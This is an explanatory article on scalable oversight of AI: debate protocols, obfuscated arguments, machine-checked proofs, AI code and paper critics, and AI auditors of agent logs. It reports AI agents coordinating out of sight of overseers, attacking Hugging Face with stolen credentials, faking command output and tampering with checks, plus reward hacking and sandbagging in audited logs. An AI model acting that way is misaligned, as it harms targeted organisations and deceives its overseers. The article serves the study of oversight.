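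An earlier protocol from 2025 handled the same kinds of problem, but it guaranteed correct results only on average over many questions, and B's winning strategy could depend on A's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues' protocol gives a guarantee for each question. It also makes honesty a dominant strategy, so an honest debater doesn't need to guess what its opponent will do. They also proved that the protocol is close to the best possible. If even the best breakdown of a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box must ask human judges, or their equivalent, on the order of ρᵈ questions. They call the protocol "instance-optimal" because this holds for each claim, not just the worst ones.

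The drawback is that A cannot use a fragile argument even when its conclusion is true, and the natural argument in the programmer's problem is fragile. If A argues that a 1,400-line change is safe because each line is safe, one bad line defeats the conclusion, and ρ is 1,400. The ledger has the same problem. A total is right only if A is right about both halves, so the sensitivity is 2 at each of ten levels, which multiplies to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Random sampling does no better than the B that guessed. When every step matters and B cannot find the bad one, the lower bound rules out a shortcut if each step needs a person's judgement. Formal proofs avoid this limit because a computer can check each step by fixed rules.

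### Certificates and machine-checked proof

Debate helps a judge settle a disagreement, but a certificate, which the judge can check without trusting its source, can make the disagreement irrelevant. A failing test is a certificate for a critic's objection. A formal proof can justify the lack of an objection by establishing that a program never does something, or that a theorem has no exceptions, even if the system that wrote the proof is deceptive.

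Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, a large and flexible part of Lean translates the proof into a very basic logical language, and a small part, the kernel, checks the translation step by step. An error in the large part should not let a false proof through, because the kernel checks whatever that part produces. The kernel can have bugs too, so programmers have written several versions of it in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

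Machine checking can let people verify a proof that is too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's Claude model and announced in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared full confidence in the proof a day after the announcement. One independently written kernel checked it in 28 minutes. By contrast, twelve referees spent four years on a 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres and could say only that they were 99% certain.

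Without a formal proof, readers have to search for errors themselves. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, summarising Retraction Watch, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another fourteen. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only errors found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs not checked in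 Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A proof checker catches mistakes such as sign errors, but it cannot catch a proof of the wrong statement. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk: the formal statement may differ from what people meant, and only a human can take responsibility for that. The risk arose in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean and passes the checkers, including some that members of the community built. Mathematicians continued to debate whether it answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

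In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean", which Xataka applies to the Riemann hypothesis. Is the formal statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Software can do most of the checking for the last three. It can also list the axioms, or starting assumptions, that a proof uses. Otherwise, an author could slip in a false axiom and prove anything from it. The first question needs a person who understands the subject. For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because the statement fits on one line and was already in Lean's shared mathematical library, so whoever wrote the proof hadn't written the statement.

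Software seldom comes with a statement that short. Suppose the author model proves that its login change never accepts an expired login. A formal statement of this needs a definition of "expired". If the definition uses the same wrong clock as line 212, the proof will pass and expired logins will keep working. The programmer can find this mistake by reading the definition, which should be far shorter than 1,400 lines, but not by rechecking the proof. If an author model gains from having its work accepted, the company should not let it write that definition unsupervised. A critic can attack the definition as well as the code, and it only has to show the programmer one example, such as a login that expired an hour ago but that the definition still counts as valid.

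## What if nobody can point to the error?

In the ledger dispute, B loses its case if it picks the wrong half of A's argument even once. Perfect debaters never make that mistake, but Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested how well real debaters do, with people in every role. The debaters argued about physics problems. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had answered at least one easier physics question wrong, so they were unlikely to work out the answers alone.

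At first, dishonest debaters avoided defeat with vague or evasive answers, and the researchers rewrote the rules to stop them. But they found no remedy for another tactic, in which a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer, with a fatal error that neither side could find. The researchers called this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics problem they had been studying.

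### Knowing that an argument is wrong, but not where

A debater can defend a false conclusion C by picking a relevant statement P that has an even chance of being true, then asserting both "P" and "if P, then C". Because C is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but neither debater knows which. The debater can split each assertion into two more in a similar way, and there will still be only one false assertion in the whole argument, even after ten rounds of splitting have produced 1,024 steps.

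A judge who checks 20 of these steps at random has about a 2% chance of finding the wrong one, and would need to check 922 to have a 90% chance. The false argument therefore passes all 20 checks about 98% of the time, while a sound argument of the same length always passes. If the judge initially thought the argument had a 50% chance of being wrong, finding no error in 20 checks should lower that only to 49.5%.

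The debaters' statements don't help either, because an honest critic can only say that the false argument has an error somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about the sound one. In Christiano's earlier post, a team told its employer that a problem was grave but too subtle to explain. Here, an honest team might have to say that too.

A critic could know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument fails, as an example from cryptography shows. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, and a standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But a debater who could reliably identify a false claim for any choice of X could factor the number, and nobody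 knows a practical way to do that.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would defeat a good judge. The honest side could explain that finding a mistake in a proof about primality is much easier than factoring, so a failed search for errors is reassuring in the first case but not the second. In the physics arguments, the judge had no similar way to tell whether a failed search was reassuring. Honest arguments were also long. The researchers counted around 30 claims in each of two honest arguments, with less than half of each argument written out. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unrealistic.

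The difficulty is partly that an expert, such as a physicist, may recognise an answer from having solved many similar problems. Explaining it to a layperson takes steps the physicist never used and cannot quickly check. Writing out every step, as doubly-efficient debate requires, may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even if an argument is short in a form an AI can judge, it can be far too long to produce in a form a person can judge. The debaters can then explore only one path through it, so an obfuscated argument can succeed.

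Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because many of its steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to fail. They also believed that many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind. Their evidence is limited because the debaters were human and the researchers had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. But making an argument whose flaw is hard to find requires no special knowledge of physics, and a model trained to win debates could discover how to do it too.

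### Paying for probabilities

A critic that says "there is an error somewhere" still gives useful information if it can attach an honest probability to that claim. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) build a protocol on this idea in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. B estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the false one, and A has to show that the estimates are wrong.

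1. A answers a yes-or-no question, and B states the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at those odds and pays A a small sum if the draw matches A's answer.
2. A says whether B's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. B gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The protocol draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim from B's probabilities and works out what the results imply for the original claim. A wins the gap between this and B's earlier figure if it named the right direction, and loses the gap if it named the wrong one. B's gains and losses are the reverse of A's.
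5. A picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the draw.

Suppose B gives a claim a 70% probability, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 40%. If A said 70% was too high, A wins 0.3 of the stake on average. The stakes grow each round, so if B lies early and stays consistent for a while, it still loses more at the end than it gained.

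Suppose A defends a false conclusion with ten steps that must all hold, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. B says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives each step a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. (If B treated the steps as independent, it would imply a 35% chance that all ten hold, so it has to state how they depend on each other.) A picks a step and says that 90% is too low. A wins 0.1 if the step is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so it wins nothing on average. Saying "too high" is no better. A doesn't collect the first payment either, because B gave the conclusion no chance at the start. A therefore gains nothing from the obfuscation, even though nobody found the error.

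An honest A with a suitable argument can expect at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹,

where d is the number of times the debate moves down to a subclaim and ρ limits how fragile the argument may be. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. This is the stability assumption, and ρ turns out to be the same measure of fragility that the previous section used for the argument about 99 papers. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest payment is 1/256 of the final stake, so training would need many debates to detect the difference between honesty and dishonesty.

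Stability excludes arguments in which one bad step among many overturns the conclusion. Suppose A makes a sound argument of 20 steps that must all hold, with ρ = 4 and d = 1. A dishonest B can claim that exactly one step is false and give each a 95% chance of being true. When a person confirms the step A picks, B loses 0.05, but it has kept A from collecting the first reward, worth 0.0625, so lying benefits B. An honest B would say the same thing about an obfuscated argument, so the protocol cannot distinguish the two cases and protects the judge by rejecting both arguments.

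### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that if A knows the answers to its subclaims and has a stable argument, it can secure the honest payment on average against any B, however powerful. It also shows that whatever A does, and whether or not its argument is stable, some B can limit A's average winnings to the honest payment multiplied by the share of questions A answers correctly, plus a small error η. A company could therefore track A's average winnings during training, and if they stayed below the level the theorem predicts for honest play, it would know that training had not succeeded.

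The theorem shows that a suitable B exists, but not how to train one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct B by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the truth, which nobody would have in practice. They describe B's effort as comparable to A's, but that understates their upper bound, which contains the factor 2³ᑫ / η², where q is the number of subclaims at each split and η is the error. For ten subclaims, 2³ᑫ is about a billion. If η is 1% of the honest payment of 1/256, dividing by η² multiplies the bound by about another 650 million. A trained critic might need far less effort, since these figures come from a proof technique. The proof also lets B use A's abilities at every step, so it doesn't cover a critic that lacks the author model's knowledge.

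An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The last three of its six authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version includes the correction. Four of the six, Li and colleagues, designed the later protocol in the previous section, which needs the same stability.

For code, the theory suggests asking for redundancy. If the author model supplies many overlapping tests of its login change, the programmer's confidence doesn't have to depend on any one of them. An author model that puts everything into one tangled function may be unable to supply such tests, and the critic can then give the change a low probability without finding a bug. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest sending arguments that depend on every step, such as mathematical proofs, to a proof checker, and using debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

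### When the last step is a matter of opinion

Some work suits neither method. Suppose a model recommends that a city replace its public housing programme with rent subsidies, and the debate comes down to whether landlords would raise rents in response. If 55% of the human judges say yes, a debater that predicted 55% has predicted the judges perfectly but has not shown what landlords would do. These protocols treat human judgement as the final authority, so at best they produce the answer that people would reach by judging every small question. If people share a mistaken belief about landlords, a verdict that is correct by this standard will contain the same mistake.

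Research plans are also difficult because many of their requirements are unstated. Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent doing quantitative social science, where many decisions have several reasonable options. Perhaps nobody told the agent not to calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then analyse the most surprising one. A critic can object to such a choice only if the critic or the judge recognises it as a fault.

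How much a critic can help here depends partly on whether evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, which researchers have long disputed. Christiano thinks it is, and expects people to hand much of AI safety research to AI systems. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disagrees. Both take the danger from AI seriously. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will disempower humanity.

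The best example on Christiano's side comes from software security, in a reply beneath Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Telling whether a program has a vulnerability is very hard, but checking a correct claim that it has one is usually easy. If the judge cannot follow the explanation, the person who found the vulnerability can attack the program while the judge watches. The reply also mentions a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, where laypeople can recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone points it out.

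Wentworth's essay starts with a mathematical counterexample. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. In the discussion, Wentworth adds that writing secure software is easier than verifying that given software is secure. The reply to both points is that a customer doesn't have to verify arbitrary work. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the customer can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Prover-estimator debate treats fragile arguments the same way, and both approaches reject some good work.

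Wentworth gives a better example in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*. A badly arranged chair, desk and screen can hold a person's neck at an awkward angle. The person adjusts without noticing, the pain comes later, and its cause isn't obvious. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the problem. Wentworth thinks most goods have unnoticed flaws like this, and that safety research done by AI would too, because the people commissioning it wouldn't know what to pay attention to.

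Several commenters object that a flawed chair doesn't show that making chairs is easier than judging them, since most people who built their own would end up with a worse one. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal for using AI in safety research, similarly argues that recognising a good idea can be difficult and still be much easier than having one. That seems right as a reply to the general claim, but Wentworth's argument about AI requires a much weaker one. If people's survival depends on a single property of a system that they cannot verify, being able to verify the rest hardly helps.

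In the security example, someone has already raised an objection, and the judge can test it. With the chair, a critic would have to find a fault that nobody has raised. It might do so by predicting that the buyer's neck will hurt after three hours, which the buyer can check in an afternoon. The judge can't run a test like that on a plan whose faults take decades to appear. One commenter lists zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil as ideas that looked good until people had built or sold them on a large scale. A critic could have foreseen the trouble and still had no evidence to show the judge in time.

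One response is to begin with research that experiments can check. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that AI systems doing such work could test and improve evaluation methods, including scalable oversight, and so help with research that is harder to judge. This would also give people a track record by which to judge the systems, though it would come from a different kind of work.

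### Learning from the judge's verdicts

Most theory of debate has assumed that the debaters already know, or can compute, what will convince the judge. A model in training has to learn this from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that learning matters more than computing power, because an advanced AI's advantage over people is likely to lie in what it has learned about the world. In their model, a proposer suggests an answer and a responder argues against it. Both see the judge's verdict, but they never see the correct answer and don't know exactly how the judge decides. The judge's standards stay fixed while the debaters learn, and the measure of success is how rarely the proposer suggests a wrong answer.

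One of their examples shows how a critic that always agrees can keep a proposer repeating a wrong answer. The same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and the proposer can use either of two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the truth whatever the critic replies, but with the weak one, the critic's reply decides the verdict. The proposer doesn't know which is which, so it picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until it loses. It has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the critic always agrees, a proposer that starts this way wins every round and never changes, so 1,000 rounds produce at least 250 wrong answers on average. If the critic always objects, the average is at most 1.5.

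A common way of scoring debaters counts only their defeats. In the worst case, this gives every critic the same score, including these two, because a proposer that is always right and argues well will beat any critic every time. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the defeats that the critic could have avoided. Someone training a code critic could likewise choose not to penalise it when it finds no bugs in sound code.

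Opposition isn't always the best arrangement, though. In another constructed example, the debaters already know the right answer to every question but one, and they would learn that one from a single verdict. They don't know which arguments will win. Debaters that cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. Opponents that each limit their avoidable defeats as well as possible can still be wrong in half of all rounds, because limiting those defeats does little to limit wrong answers. The researchers suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. But they assume that the cooperating debaters share the aim of finding the truth, and a judge who isn't sure of a critic's motives can't assume that.

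Even with cooperation, a few wrong verdicts can do disproportionate harm. Suppose the best debaters would make 20 mistakes with a judge who is always right, but the actual judge is wrong in 100 of 10,000 rounds. For some kinds of judge, ignoring constant factors, the debaters then make about 2,000 mistakes, so a 1% error rate in the verdicts becomes 20% in the answers. By the same rough count, ordinary learning from labelled examples would produce about 165 mistakes on a problem of the same difficulty with 100 wrong labels. These are worst cases from a mathematical model, and training on real debates may produce fewer mistakes. That would be hard to check on a question like the one about landlords, because nobody has the correct answers needed to count the judge's errors.

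## How many real flaws do AI critics find, and how many do they invent?

Researchers can count the flaws a critic misses only if they already know which flaws the work contains. They can plant errors or ask experts to mark existing ones, then see which ones the critic reports. False objections take more labour to count because a person has to check every complaint, and studies often measure them loosely or not at all.

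### Faults in summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They then asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

People with this help reported about 50% more faults. Adopting a critique took little effort, so some of the extra faults might have been invented. To check this, the researchers had some writers put a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw in their summaries and later judge the faults that readers reported. Even with help, readers found the deliberate flaw only 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it. The writers accepted 71% of the faults reported with help as valid, against 73% of those reported without it, so the critic did not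 make readers noticeably more careless. Valid faults per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4.

The same study compared three abilities: generating a good answer, discriminating between sound and flawed answers, and critiquing (describing a flaw so that a person can recognise it). A model that discriminates better than it generates can tell that some of its own answers are poor. If it discriminates better than it critiques, it can tell that an answer is flawed without being able to show a person why.

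Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to fault than smaller models' answers. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models' ability to describe flaws was catching up with their ability to tell which answers were flawed as the models grew. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they don't put into their critiques.

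A critic could therefore rate the programmer's login change as probably flawed when asked for a yes or no, but still write nothing about line 900. It wouldn't necessarily be hiding the flaw, since these models learned by imitating critiques that people had written, and nobody rewarded them for leaving flaws out. A developer can look at both outputs, because the probabilities the model gives "yes" and "no" are easy to read. A high probability of a flaw with no flaw named would be a reason to keep looking, though the programmer would have no specific flaw to check.

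### More bugs found, more bugs invented

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. They tested it on two kinds of bug. Contractors planted the first kind in ChatGPT's code, then described each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The second kind were bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself and a human rater had already noticed.

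The planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average, but they differed from the mistakes a model makes on its own. At least one person had already found each of the natural bugs, which were more realistic. Neither set contained natural bugs that everyone had overlooked, which are the ones a programmer most needs a critic to find.

Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the model's to a human's 63% of the time on the natural bugs. They preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time on the planted bugs, and it caught substantially more of those bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues say the reviewers fell behind mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they didn't know some of the programming libraries.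 They expected that some people could still outperform the models.

In these tests, models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers searched over 28 samples for each piece of code and chose the critique with the highest value of

predicted human rating + k × number of passages criticised.

A larger k favours longer critiques, which miss fewer serious problems but contain more false or petty objections. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training later models, because it was too expensive to collect data and train a model separately at each one.

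People working with CriticGPT balanced catching real bugs against avoiding invented ones better than CriticGPT did alone at any setting. They started from its draft and kept, edited or deleted its comments. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented bugs and petty complaints, though still more than people produced unaided. The reviewers deleted comments more often than they added them, so they did more to filter the critic's objections than to add ones it had missed.

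The critic also found errors in answers, most of them without code, that a human rater had called "flawless". When it criticized such an answer, a second person read the criticism and marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. In the other 76%, the reviewer considered the criticism minor or wrong. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The 24% and 6% aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had criticized, and reading a criticism may itself have lowered people's ratings. Still, the exercise found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT's training data.

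McAleese and colleagues called the rate of invented bugs and petty complaints "still quite high". Their code samples were short, with no multi-file projects, and they didn't study bugs spread across many lines, the kind a 1,400-line login change could easily contain.

### Finding the right error

Later tests check whether a model that calls work flawed has found the actual flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects worked solutions to problems in medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts confirmed which solutions were sound and marked or described the errors in the others. The researchers then asked models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. The models date from late 2024 to spring 2025, so the best current critics probably do better.

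On overall verdicts, some results were already excellent. Among 633 solutions to Python problems, about half of them flawed, the best model's score implies only about 12 wrong verdicts. On difficult science questions the best score was 0.80. Recchia and colleagues used the F1 score, which here equals

2c / (2c + m + a),

where c is the number of sound solutions the model accepts, m the number of flawed ones it accepts, and a the number of sound ones it rejects. The science set had 191 sound and 191 flawed solutions. A critic that never made a false objection but passed 96 of the flawed solutions would score 0.80, and so would one that caught every flaw but rejected 64 of the sound solutions. The programmer would want to use these two critics very differently, so the score is little help without the separate error rates.

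The share of flawed cases in which the model named the right error is easier to interpret:

| Material containing the error | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences in answers about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences in answers about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Solutions to problems that use a mathematical theorem | 87% | not tested |
| Solutions to difficult science questions | 69% | not tested |
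| Arguments about whether a Python program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

The human results are imprecise. The 34% comes from a single clinician, and a panel might have done better. Even experts can disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. When Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model the correct science solutions as well as the flawed ones, it identified the same first error as the experts 79% of the time. So some of the gap between 69% and 100% probably reflects disagreement about where the error is. The ten-point difference between 69% and 79% suggests that a model misses some errors it could find if it had the right answer. Another AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds some uncertainty.

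GPT-4o judged the science solutions about as well as some stronger models but was worse at naming the errors. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between discriminating and critiquing.

The last row of the table matters most for anyone who scores critics only on their verdicts. Suppose a critic says the login change is broken because of line 340, when the real fault is on line 212. Its verdict counts as correct, but the programmer may rewrite line 340 and ship the code with the fault still in it. A second critic reading the first one's report might also miss the mistake, because the best model explained what was wrong with such arguments in only 40% of cases.

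### Reviewing 22,977 papers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AI critics on live submissions to AAAI, a large AI research conference, in autumn 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. It examined each paper in five stages, with the ability to run code and search the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

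To measure misses, Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert errors into papers that the conference had accepted a year earlier, producing 783 altered versions. The full system caught 64% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for a single request for a review. It did best on errors in technical correctness (76% caught) and worst on errors concerning a paper's significance (45%). The stage that dealt specifically with significance had caught 53% of the significance errors, so the system found some errors that it then left out of the finished review, and a person reading only that review could not tell.

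This test counted planted errors, so it provides little evidence about false objections. The system's instructions also required a detailed list of weaknesses in every review, so even an excellent paper would get one. The closest evidence comes from a survey with 5,834 responses, which used a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points better than human reviews at identifying technical errors, but also 0.22 points more prone to making technical errors and 0.38 points more prone to dwelling on minor issues. In written comments, people complained that the AI reviews misread equations and tables and judged a paper's importance poorly. Participation was voluntary, and authors may resent an objection because it is correct, so these ratings can't replace a count of false objections.

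Among reviewers and the committee members above them, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. This is a good reason to use both AI and human reviewers rather than treat a clean AI review as sufficient.

Another conference, Agents4Science, gave the AI more power. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), three AI reviewers scored 253 papers, and only the 79 with high enough averages went on to human experts. The experts, who didn't see the AI reviews, accepted 48 of these and rejected the other 31 (39%). The trial couldn't show how many of the 174 papers screened out by the AI reviewers the experts would have accepted.

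### When people cannot read the work themselves

In August 2026, investigators had to rely on AI critics to review work they had no time to read. The previous month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in hacking tests had found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes more than 70,000 messages and files and some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

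The researchers delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while making an early chart, and the researchers took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed a technique that agents had used to fake the recorded output of their commands. A later search for tampering led the researchers to at least 96 successful cases.

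The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that summarised this incident did not make the deception clear, and a second suggested that the summary might have been too harsh because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

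Wijk and colleagues checked the agents' work against independent answers where they could find them. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the analysis agents built a method for estimating them. To test it, the researchers removed known times one by one and compared each with its estimate. Across about 139,000 comparisons, the median error was 12 seconds. Most of these comparisons were easy because known times were often close together. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

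In another check, an analysis agent searched an early set of transcripts to find who wrote 15 messages about the attack, and it traced three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, so the agent had missed at least half of those it could have found. The researchers later obtained a fuller set of transcripts and told an agent to keep trying new methods when a search failed. It found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and the likely source of six more.

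Checks like these work for times and authors, which have definite answers, but less well for summaries of an agent's motives. The researchers spot-checked such summaries by hand, but the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers didn't have time to read much of the output from several searches. They didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected it. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage but expects that to change with future models. Even so, the three researchers could not have done a similar investigation by hand in the time they had.

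### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, followed up on the doubts in METR's report by testing AI auditors on agent logs that human reviewers had labelled. The logs included reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without doing the intended task better, and sandbagging, where it hides what it can do. In one log, an agent had edited the function that measured its performance so that the agent would always pass, and every auditor they asked recognised this as reward hacking.

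The auditors included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Hall and Thompson allowed false alarms on 5% of the clean logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging was staged by researchers, who told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its recorded reasoning, so the 80% may not hold for a model that sandbags unprompted. Two newer Claude models refused to label the logs, which is easy to distinguish from reporting that the logs were clean.

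The usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on how common the misbehaviour is. Suppose a company has 10,000 logs and 1% of them contain sandbagging. An auditor with these error rates flags 80 of the 100 bad logs and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about six in seven alarms are false. If 10% of the logs were bad, an auditor with the same error rates would flag 800 bad logs and 450 clean ones, and most alarms would be correct.

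In the 1% case, 20 bad logs also raise no alarm, and catching more of them would mean more false alarms. Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested could not feasibly catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but were very useful for estimating how common it is.

An estimate of that kind can correct for the auditor's known errors:

share of bad logs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

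In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of all logs, and (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) gives the true misbehaviour rate of 1%. But the correction needs accurate error rates, especially when misbehaviour is rare. If the auditor's false-alarm rate on the company's own logs were 5.5% and the company still assumed 5%, it would estimate 1.7%.

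## Do people judge better with an AI's critique or debate?

An auditor that catches 80% of bad logs is of little use if the person reading its reports acts on the wrong ones. In critique experiments by Saunders, McAleese and their colleagues, people reported more real flaws when an AI helped them. But the programmer also has to judge the whole change, and noticing more flaws doesn't guarantee a better verdict. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether people reach the right answer more often when AI systems, or people standing in for AI systems, argue in front of them.

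### Debates about stories

In the first of these experiments, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for either the right or a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories, and to pick out supporting quotations (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers, with access to the whole story. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not, possibly because the writers did not respond to each other's arguments. A follow-up added written rebuttals and allowed five minutes per question (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also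 read the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a story they had not read. In each debate, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers. The debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, could reveal short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine. In a consultancy, a single consultant argued for one answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opposing debater could have quoted.

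Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued alone, judges were right more often if it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), so an opponent had few convincing false arguments to expose.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better arguments from a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, by generating 16 versions of each and keeping the most persuasive (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*). People who couldn't see the story were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy and more persuasive consultants lowered it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the team behind the human debates notes that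 the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so it was unusually easy to fool, which weakens the result for consultants.

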